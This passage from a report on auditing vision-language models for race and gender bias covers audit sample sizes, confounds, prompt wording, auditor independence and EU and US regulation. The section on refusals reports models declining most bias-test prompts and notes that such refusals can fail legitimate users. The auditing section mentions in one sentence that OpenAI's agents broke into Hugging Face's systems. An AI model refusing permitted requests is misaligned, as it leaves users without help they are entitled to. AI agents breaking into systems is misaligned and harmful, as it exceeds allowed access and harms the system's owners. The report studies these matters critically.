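5. Test the whole system, including the cameras, the cut-off score, the word filter and the guard who decides whom to stop. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their searches used short captions and close-up faces, and did not cover how users interpret the results.
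6. Examine combined groups, such as older Black women, as well as each characteristic separately.
7. Publish the results and fix the faults, or cancel the purchase.
8. Retest with new images, since the seller may have tuned the repair to the old ones. Then monitor real searches, and repeat the audit whenever the seller changes the model.

The sixth step matters because differences in error rates between subgroups can cancel out. Suppose the search misses 6% of Black women and 6% of White men, but only 2% of Black men and 2% of White women. If the four groups are the same size, the miss rate is 4% for each race and 4% for each gender. An audit that checked race and gender separately would find no disparity.

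### How many images an audit needs

Small samples can hide a large difference in error rates. To compare two groups with error rates p_A and p_B, the number of images needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For error rates of 2% and 4%, the bracket is 0.058 and the denominator 0.0004, so n is about 1,140. The last column of the table covers 14 groups, one for each combination of FairFace's seven racial categories and two genders.

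| Error rates to tell apart | Images per group | Images for 14 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 2,700 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 16,000 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 54,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 330,000 |

The last row uses the false-match rates from the hypothetical police search. It shows that a doubling in these rates is very hard to detect in a test, even though the doubling would put many extra people under suspicion.

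Even 16,000 images may be too few. Fourteen groups make 91 pairs, and at the 5% level four or five of them would differ "significantly" by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 91 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 2,700 images per group. The images should also show different people, because 20 pictures of one volunteer are not 20 independent tests.

Many studies use far smaller sets. The web page of the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* lists 597 photographs, showing 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino people. A comparison of the Black and White participants would detect a difference between rates of 2% and 4% only about a fifth of the time. The set is big enough to detect the very large gaps in "criminal" labels that Birhane and colleagues found with it, but a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that no gap exists.

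The database has better labels than most because its subjects stated their own race and gender, which is partly why Ghate and colleagues chose it over FairFace.

An audit that uses a small sample can find bias against the wrong group. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted whether people leaving prison would reoffend. The model predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for White people, by seven percentage points. The simulated audits found a gap in the opposite direction over 10% of the time with samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of the time with samples of 500. Ordinary sampling error would reverse only about 5% of audits with 500 people, so much of that 25% probably comes from the way the simulation retrained the model and resampled the data. But an auditor who accepts whatever small sample a company offers still risks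 accusing it of the wrong bias.

### What can distort the results

More images don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. An artificial list of labels can cause this. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding the word "child" to the list halved the rate of insulting labels for teenagers. The hospital avoids this problem by using queries its staff would actually type.

Backgrounds are another cause, because the surroundings often differ between pictures of women and pictures of men. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four widely used photo collections, balancing the numbers of women and men. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. A classifier given the picture with the person blacked out was correct 58% to 66% of the time.

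The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and measured the models' bias again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model, by 20% on average, and that of a small CLIP model by 17%. Weakly blurring the backgrounds in one collection changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a large change can reflect a small original score. Lighting, which hardly differed between pictures of women and men in most of the collections, had little effect.

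Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests don't accurately measure gender bias, and recommend publishing each score with its sensitivity to such changes. They are right for tests of whether a model reacts to gender itself. But the hospital also needs to know how the software performs with the backgrounds in its own footage. If the software misses women because they more often stand near cluttered desks, women still get worse results. The audit therefore needs ordinary footage to measure whether women get worse results, and controlled pictures to find out why.

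Group labels can be wrong too. When two annotators labelled the race of people in LAION-400M images for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement had a kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If they used seven categories equally often, they agreed on about 70% of the images. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian.

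Such disagreements usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 2% and 4%, the groups are equally large, and annotators put 15% of each group in the other. The measured rates become 2.3% and 3.7%, and detecting the gap takes about 2,300 images per group instead of 1,140. Using images of volunteers who state their own race and gender avoids much of this problem. Perceived labels are still useful for testing discrimination based on appearance, such as when a guard stops people because they look Middle Eastern.

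### Changing only the face

Auditors can control the background by editing photos. In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same. In a check of the resulting 480 pictures, race and gender appeared as intended in 97.9%.

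Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then did three tasks:

- They compared two versions of the same photograph and chose who earned more, who was better educated or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.
- They chose a salary band or level of education for one person.
- They recommended a salary on the basis of a portrait and a short biography. Every portrait appeared with each of 50 biographies for that occupation, which made 24,000 combinations.

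In the first task, the models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. Black women often lost the income comparisons against nearly every other group, while White men often won. In the second task, four models put men in higher salary bands, but on education GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. In the third, changing only the face could change the recommended salary. The effect was largest for chief executives, and its direction varied between models and occupations.

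The fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, often gave the same answer to every multiple-choice question, so its answers differed very little between groups. A model that keeps giving one answer will look fair on this kind of measure even if it treats groups differently on other tasks.

The most useful result for auditors is a comparison with ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini's answers about each group departed from its answers overall, with 0 meaning no difference. For salary bands, the figure for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 with ordinary photographs and 2.1 with edited photographs. For Black people, it was 19.4 and 3.9. Clothes and settings may therefore explain much of the apparent racial bias in the ordinary photographs, although the two collections also differ in other ways. For education, however, the figures for three of the five racial groups were higher with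 the edited photographs.

The study has only eight original photographs per occupation, and the editor may have changed people's apparent age or expression. The hospital could still use the method to check whether the score for "person in a hospital gown" falls when only the face changes, but it could not use edited pictures to check whether its cameras lose detail on dark skin at night, because the editor would have to invent that detail.

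### Five wordings of the same question

The wording of a question can also change an audit's result. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRAS, a bias test covering gender, race, age and skin tone. It uses 5,010 face pictures, 100 character traits and five wordings, such as "Is the person in the image kind?" and "Does the person look kind?" Five open models each answered about 2.5 million questions, and the researchers recorded the probability of "yes". The answers varied significantly with the wording, so an audit that uses only one wording could miss or exaggerate a bias.

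The GRAS Bias Score runs from 0 to 100. For each of four characteristics, it counts the traits for which at least one of the five wordings gives a statistically significant difference between groups, then averages the counts. The models scored between 98 and 100, which Malik and colleagues call extremely high and concerning.

That conclusion is too strong, because the score measures whether differences exist and ignores their size. With thousands of pictures, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant. Even an unbiased model would score above 0, because each trait has five chances to produce a significant result. If the wordings behaved independently, chance alone would give a score of about 23. Scores this close to the maximum also can't help anyone choose between models.

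The table shows results from a more informative part of the study. For each group, it gives the percentage of 50 negative traits, such as "cruel" and "dishonest", for which the group's average probability of "yes" was above the overall average in at least one wording. Skin tones run from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Group | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
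| Women | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 86 | 100 | 62 | 98 | 72 |
| Skin tone 1 | 22 | 58 | 6 | 44 | 0 |
| Skin tone 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Skin tone 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

Four of the five models associated the darkest skin with nearly every negative trait. BLIP-2, an exception the paper's text doesn't mention, did so for the next two darkest tones instead. Very light skin did worse than medium skin in most models, so results did not steadily improve as skin got lighter. The table doesn't give the size of the differences, and the researchers didn't control for facial expression.

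### When refusals look like fairness

A model that declines to answer can't give a biased answer, and a careless auditor may count refusals as successes. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions, the model refuses 90, and four of its ten answers are stereotyped. The bias rate is 4% across all questions but 40% across the answers. Auditors should report both figures, and count refusals for each group as a separate result. A refusal can also be a failure, for example when a blind user asks what a friend is wearing.

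*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse bias-test prompts by hand-checking replies to 300 prompts from each of four existing tests. Depending on the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of the prompts and GPT-5 refused 49% to 97%. Three open models refused 35% to 94%.

Their own method asks nothing about the person in the picture. The user attaches a face photograph with a note such as "I've attached my photo", then makes an unrelated request. The researchers compare the replies for different faces. They tested 20 models in three tasks:

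- Write a story about an imaginary person.
- Explain a college-level term, such as "linear algebra".
- Answer multiple-choice exam questions.

No model refused in the sample checked. Characters in the stories were more often mechanics when the user's photograph showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. The score for this skew is the average distance from equal shares, multiplied by 100. For example, if 80% of the nurses appeared in stories written for women, the score for nurses would be 30. On gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and the worst model, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 48.0. Across gender and race, the four commercial models averaged 19.0 and the 16 open models averaged 29.3.

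The explanations are weaker evidence. Another model judged which explanation of a term was more technical, using 100 photographs per group. With 100 comparisons per term, chance would produce a gender score of about 4, and most models scored between 2 and 5. A few open models scored above 10, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A model's score on one task barely predicted its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21, so the hospital can't use a fair result in story writing as evidence about camera searches. Hirota and colleagues suggest that commercial models are less biased partly because companies keep monitoring and correcting them. That explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

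### Who should do the audit

No single auditor has good access, independence and a strong reason to look for faults:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, training data and internal tests | Low | Avoid scandals, but sell the product |
| Deployer, such as the hospital | Real searches and their outcomes, but seldom the model | Partial | Avoid incidents, but justify the purchase |
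| Outside researcher or journalist | Often only what the public can see | High | Publish something important |
| Regulator | Records that the law lets it demand | High | Enforce the law, often with few staff |

Access to a model's internals may matter less than auditors often assume. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an auditing program estimate how unequally each treated two groups. More test queries reduced the estimates' average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing program was reasonably large. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because unequal results are visible in a system's outputs. That should also be true of image search, though the effect sizes may not carry over, since these classifiers used five numbers as input.

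Access to the model's internal calculations mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at spotting this, and could do better only with internal access. The hospital can also protect itself by testing the installed product without telling the seller which searches are tests.

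Companies can severely restrict outside auditors. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

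Who pays an auditor also affects its independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out four grades of independence: self-review, review by another team under the same managers, review by an outside firm that the audited company pays, and review by an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall into the third grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, choose their own measures and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

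An AI auditor may not be independent of the product it audits, because two systems built on the same model may miss the same faults. If the product and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 5.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

### Which audits lead to change

An audit can meet every formal requirement without changing anything. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research on New York City's rules for hiring software, which an audit can satisfy while assessing bias incompletely. Critics call this "audit washing" because the audit makes a bad system look respectable.

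Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies and a selection of work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments. They found that journalists' audits had the most impact, while the effects of academic audits were often unclear. For example, journalists' investigations of Facebook's housing adverts contributed to a legal settlement that required the company to stop using one of its targeting tools. However, the comparison favours journalists because the review covered two prominent news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, but hundreds of ordinary academic papers.

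Audits seem to have had more effect when they named a particular product and demanded a particular change. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit and set its scope. It stopped using facial analysis only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused it of misrepresenting the auditor's findings.

People without technical training can start an audit. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) includes the Google Photos case, in which a user noticed a fault that the company's own tests had missed. But users can report only what they see. A visitor stopped by a guard may suspect the camera search, but can't know how often it is wrong about other people. The hospital should therefore tell people when a search led to a stop, and give them somewhere to complain. Before signing the contract, it should also let patients and staff help decide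 which failures would rule out the purchase, since consulting them afterwards can change very little.

Publishing the results helps other buyers, because if the hospital cancels quietly, the next one may buy the same software. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that media coverage was often a turning point in getting organisations to abandon harmful systems, but that sellers could continue supplying them to others.

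### Privacy and sensitive data

An audit of this kind requires data on people's race, disability and other sensitive characteristics. The objection is that collecting it creates a new danger. A leaked list could reveal who is disabled, the hospital could use the data for other purposes, and patients may feel unable to refuse a request from the people treating them.

Leaving out data about people's backgrounds doesn't prevent discrimination. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a Dutch system for checking student grants that used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. It still disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, and measuring this required some information about students' backgrounds.

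The hospital can also reduce the danger by recruiting paid volunteers instead of labelling its patients, keeping the volunteers' details away from the search software, and deleting those details after the audit. An outside auditor may need only the totals for each group. Zaccour and colleagues tested differential privacy, which adds random noise to such totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. With 1,000 people, a setting that changes each count by an average of two still gave reliable results.

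The amount of noise matters more when errors are rare. A 2% error rate in a group of 1,140 people means about 23 errors, so changing the count by two has little effect. But a stricter setting that changes each count by an average of 20 would make the result useless.

These replies work best for large groups. If only 30 wheelchair users volunteer, a 2% error rate would usually produce one error or none, and even light noise would hide it. The hospital could instead ask several of them to try the search under difficult conditions, such as a crowded corridor at night, and fix whatever fails.

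## Arguments and rules for restricting use

An audit can show that a camera search system wrongly picks out Black visitors more often than others, but someone still has to decide whether a hospital may use the system. The main arguments for restricting vision-language models support different kinds of rule, and only one argument clearly supports a ban.

### Arguments for restriction and the replies to them

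Some errors are severe and hard to reverse. A patient may die if a model misses a collapsed lung, whereas a shopper shown the wrong dress can scroll on. Defenders reply that people make biased decisions too. The fair comparison is with what would happen without the model, but that doesn't always favour the model. CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists overall, yet its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. A fault in a shared model also affects every customer, not just one town as a prejudiced officer would. However, a company can correct a model for all its customers at once, which isn't possible with officers.

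People also can't contest a decision they don't know about. If a police search returns a picture of a doctor waiting at a bus stop, she has no way of learning why officers approached her. A government could require notice and a right of appeal without banning anything. This would work better for job applications, where the employer can write to everyone who applied, than for street cameras. A camera search may score thousands of passers-by whose names the police don't know, so officers could explain themselves only to the people they stop.

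Another argument is that companies use general models in conditions very different from any they were tested in. Most tests of CLIP used clear portraits or everyday photographs, while security cameras produce small, blurred crops. A counterargument is that a narrow use can be safe if someone tests it, and that models improve. Captioners misgender women much less often than they did in 2018. But some newer models still do badly when they have to choose a pronoun, so progress on one task is weak evidence about another. Untested conditions are a stronger reason to test each use, and retest it after every update, than to ban it permanently.

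The case for a ban is much stronger for inferences with no valid basis, such as a judgement of honesty from a photograph. A better model wouldn't help, and a ban would do little harm because the predictions are worthless. The line is hard to draw because bodies do reveal some hidden facts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that looks for early signs of disease in the way patients walk. A ban should therefore name the inferences it prohibits, such as honesty or criminality, rather than cover every analysis of a face or body.

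### Four policies applied to four products

A government can prohibit a use, permit it only after an audit, permit it with human review and a right of appeal, or require only disclosure. The effects of each option depend on the product.

| Product | Prohibition | Permission after an audit | Human review and appeal | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind user's assistant | Removes private access to letters and labels | Could find misread doses, but delays improvements | A sighted helper can check, at a cost in privacy | Informs the user, but not the people in the picture |
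| Shop's image search | Prevents little harm | Expensive for a small shop | Helps sellers whose listings disappear | Enough for most shoppers |
| Chest X-ray reader | Loses any disease that only the model would have found | Can show which patients it fails | Misses disease if doctors see only flagged X-rays | Patients can't judge the risk |
| Police description search | Loses some suspects and missing people | Would produce error rates that nobody has published | Officers can check a hat, but not guilt | Gives passers-by no protection |

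For an assistant app for blind users, disclosure is the best basic rule, as long as the app also indicates when it can't read something, because the user chooses to take the risk and gains most of the benefit. A prohibition makes sense only for particular functions, such as identifying strangers from their faces.

The shop needs to give its customers little more than disclosure. Its sellers have more to lose, so when a filter hides a listing, the seller should get a reason and a person to appeal to.

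The X-ray reader needs both an audit and human review, because an audit can reveal a threshold that misses too many patients in one group, and a doctor can catch an error in one patient that audits missed.

The most defensible policy for police searches is to allow them only after an audit. This would stop them for now, because neither Flock nor Verkada has published accuracy figures by race or gender. As a result, police could fail to find a missing child whom a search would have found. A government could reduce that risk by exempting searches for missing people, but it would have to check how police use the exemption, since officers have got round Flock's rules before.

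An audit wouldn't address objections to the scale of police surveillance, because whether to accept that scale is a political choice that measuring error rates can't settle.

### The limits that developers set

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, which describes the model and its proper uses, is stricter than any of these laws. It puts every deployed use out of scope, whether commercial or not. It advises against even image search in a constrained setting unless someone has thoroughly tested the model in that setting with a fixed list of labels. Surveillance and face recognition are always out of scope, however well the model performs, because of "the lack of testing norms and checks to ensure its fair use". The card also limits CLIP's use to English.

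Many people have ignored this advice. Walmart built its recommendation embeddings on a version of CLIP, and developers have used it to build filters for sexual images. In August 2026 the download page for one version, CLIP L/14, showed 6,420,782 downloads in the previous month. Researchers download the model too, and one automated program may download it many times, so this isn't a count of products. But so many downloads are unlikely to be only for research.

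The card also doesn't cover similar models trained by others, such as OpenCLIP, which Verkada said its camera search used. OpenAI's reasons for excluding surveillance apply just as well to OpenCLIP.

CLIP's model card is hard to enforce because it only gives advice, and OpenAI can't take back copies of the model that people have downloaded. NVIDIA, which lists CLIP in its catalogue, warns that anyone who tests the model there assumes the risk of any harm from its output. That warning may protect NVIDIA from claims by its users, but the people in the users' pictures haven't agreed to take on that risk.

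Developers have more control over models that they run as a service, because they can close a customer's account. In late 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all required human review or supervision when customers used their models for consequential decisions in fields such as employment and healthcare. OpenAI also barred police from using its services to identify people in public in real time from their faces or bodies. But the companies can only act on misuse they can detect, and a request to describe a portrait looks much the same whether it comes from a blind user or from a recruiter who is rejecting applicants. A rejected applicant usually can't enforce the contract between the recruiter and the developer.

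### What EU law bans and what it calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans some uses and classes others as high-risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but they must test and document them, reduce bias and make human oversight possible. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

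| Use | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from a face or body | Banned, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
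| Sorting people by ethnic origin or health from biometric data | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Selecting job applicants | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Reading X-rays, if the software needs independent assessment as a medical device | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Ordinary captioning, shop search and product recommendation | Usually neither | None |

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly ban software that judges an applicant's honesty from a photograph, although the case for a ban is strongest for this kind of inference. The Act treats such software as a high-risk hiring tool, so from December 2027 the seller will have to show that it is suitably accurate. That may be impossible for judgements of honesty. If so, the rule would work much like a ban, but only if an authority checks.

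Gender receives little attention, although most measurements of bias in vision-language models concern it. The Commission's draft places software that sorts people by age or gender outside the high-risk category for biometric sorting, because EU data-protection law doesn't list either as a specially protected kind of data. A shop may therefore guess customers' gender to choose adverts without meeting the high-risk rules. The same software could still be high-risk if an employer used it to choose staff.

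The draft's rule on emotions also gives odd results for captions. Noting that someone is smiling isn't emotion recognition, but a system intended to infer anger from a face or posture is high-risk unless it is banned. Tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so the invented caption "An exhausted nurse waiting for a bus" would fall outside the rule, even though its most damaging word has no visible basis.

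### Police descriptions under the EU rules

The Commission's draft treats a search by clothing, such as following someone with a red scarf or a blue jacket, as outside the Act's biometric rules. A search by bodily traits may be different. The draft describes witnesses who saw a skinny woman in her mid-thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. Software that filters footage for people who fit that description may be sorting them by biometric data, even though it isn't identifying anyone.

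That still doesn't make the search illegal. The ban on inferring race has exceptions for filtering lawfully acquired biometric data and for categorising such data in law enforcement. The stricter rules for identification don't apply either if the search never compares people with a reference database. Under those rules, from December 2027, police who use face recognition on recorded footage to locate a known suspect will need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, and must ask for it within 48 hours of starting.

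The distinction between clothes and bodies works for a program that detects only red scarves, but a vision-language model's embedding of a person also reflects their body, even when the query is "red scarf". The Act defines biometric data broadly, and someone could reasonably argue that it includes such an embedding. If a court agreed, many searches that seem to concern only clothes would fall under the biometric rules.

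A police supplier could also rely on an exemption for preparatory tasks, which lets some systems on the high-risk list avoid the obligations. The draft's examples include indexing and searching. But the exemption doesn't apply if the system recommends a decision about a particular case, or if it profiles people by evaluating personal aspects such as behaviour or reliability. According to the law firm Freshfields, adding a human reviewer isn't enough to avoid the obligations.

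The Commission published these interpretations as drafts on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Even a final version would only be guidance, and courts could read the Act differently.

### Older systems and the companies that adapt them

Under the 2026 regulation, the high-risk rules apply to a product already on sale when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A company that has sold a single copy of a hiring tool by then can go on selling identical copies without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

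This spares companies from recertifying software that customers already use. It also gives them a reason to release products before December 2027, and could discourage them from later making the large changes needed to fix a biased model.

Under another provision, a company that turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of the system's provider. The original developer must normally give that company documents and technical help, unless the developer has clearly said that nobody should convert its system to high-risk use. A warning like CLIP's could therefore reduce the original developer's obligations without stopping anyone from using the system.

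The regulation makes testing for bias easier by letting companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when they can't find or correct bias any other way. They have to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it when they have finished. Organisations that only use a high-risk system, such as the hospital buying a camera search, have the same permission where bias could cause discrimination, but this permission doesn't require them to test.

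### Anti-discrimination law in the United States

No general American law covers vision-language models, but older laws against discrimination apply to employers that use them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice excludes one group and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. Other federal laws cover disability, age and housing.

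Disparate impact law is well suited to vision-language models because a rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

People stopped by the police are in a weaker position, because a claim under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally requires proof of intent to discriminate. A false-match rate twice as high for Black people wouldn't be enough on its own.

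### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. As of early December 2026, it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

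Colorado's new law relies on disclosure and appeal to regulate automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it also ends annual impact assessments. A company could therefore use a biased tool and still comply with this law if it disclosed its use of the tool and handled appeals properly, although it might break other laws.

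Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's AI law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals can't sue and that many industries likely to use such tools are exempt. Another provision, which may matter more to buyers, voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination, according to Holland & Knight's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. A software seller couldn't use its contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to an employer, and an employer couldn't pass its own to the seller.

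### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

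If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. As a rule of thumb, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

A good ratio doesn't show that a tool works. Software that rated applicants' honesty from their faces, or picked applicants at random, would score close to 1 if it selected people from every group at the same rate. *Null Compliance* (2024) also points out that the required audits cover only race and gender, so a tool that rejects disabled applicants could go undetected.

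Few employers seem to have published anything. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Most of the published audits met the 0.8 threshold. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results, because a lawyer might reasonably advise that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing evidence that could be used against the employer in a discrimination suit.

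A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since some of those employers may not use a covered tool. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only if the tool plays the predominant role in the decision. An employer can avoid the audit by giving that role to a manager, even if the manager rarely disagrees with the software.

The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in a review of 32 companies, where the city had found one. The city has since promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local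 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Disclosure by public bodies has a similar weakness. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so a tool that an agency leaves out may stay unknown. The evidence from the city shows that compulsory audits achieve little when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and hardly anyone checks, but it doesn't show that such audits can't work.

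### Getting notice, correction or compensation

Suppose the doctor applies for a hospital job in Colorado after the new law takes effect, and the employer rejects her with the help of software. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the employer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. She can also ask for the personal data it used, have factual mistakes corrected and request a meaningful human review.

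The right to correction would help if the software had recorded her as a nurse, because her licence proves otherwise. It would help much less if the software had rated her "unprofessional", because there is no record to check that judgement against. She would then need the human review, done by someone who looked at her qualifications instead of the same photograph.

To seek compensation, she would have to use anti-discrimination law. Under Title VII, she must first file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. She should keep the advertisement, her application and any notice about the tool, and, if the employer hires in New York City, ask for its bias audit. A single rejection is rarely strong evidence of discrimination, so she would probably need figures for other applicants, which a court can order the employer to disclose.

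In the EU, people harmed by a vision-language model could use data-protection law to ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and claim compensation for damage from a breach. They could also challenge an important decision that software made without meaningful human involvement. Under the AI Act, they can complain to a national authority, but the Act doesn't itself provide damages. Equality bodies can obtain a company's AI Act documents through that authority, so a complaint to an equality body may reveal more than people could find alone.

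If a social network in the EU hides a woman's pictures of the scrubs she sells, the Digital Services Act generally entitles her to a reason. All but the smallest platforms must also let her appeal free of charge, and can't rely on software alone to decide the appeal. She has no similar right to be told when a recommender simply ranks her pictures low.

Her position is worst after a police search. In the United States she could complain to the department, request its search records under public-records law or sue over an unlawful stop, but only if she knows a search took place. Footage and logs may not be kept for long, so she should quickly ask the department in writing to preserve them. In 2026 Colorado's legislature considered a bill to regulate police use of surveillance technology, including how agencies store and share the data, but postponed it indefinitely, according to the Colorado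 General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.
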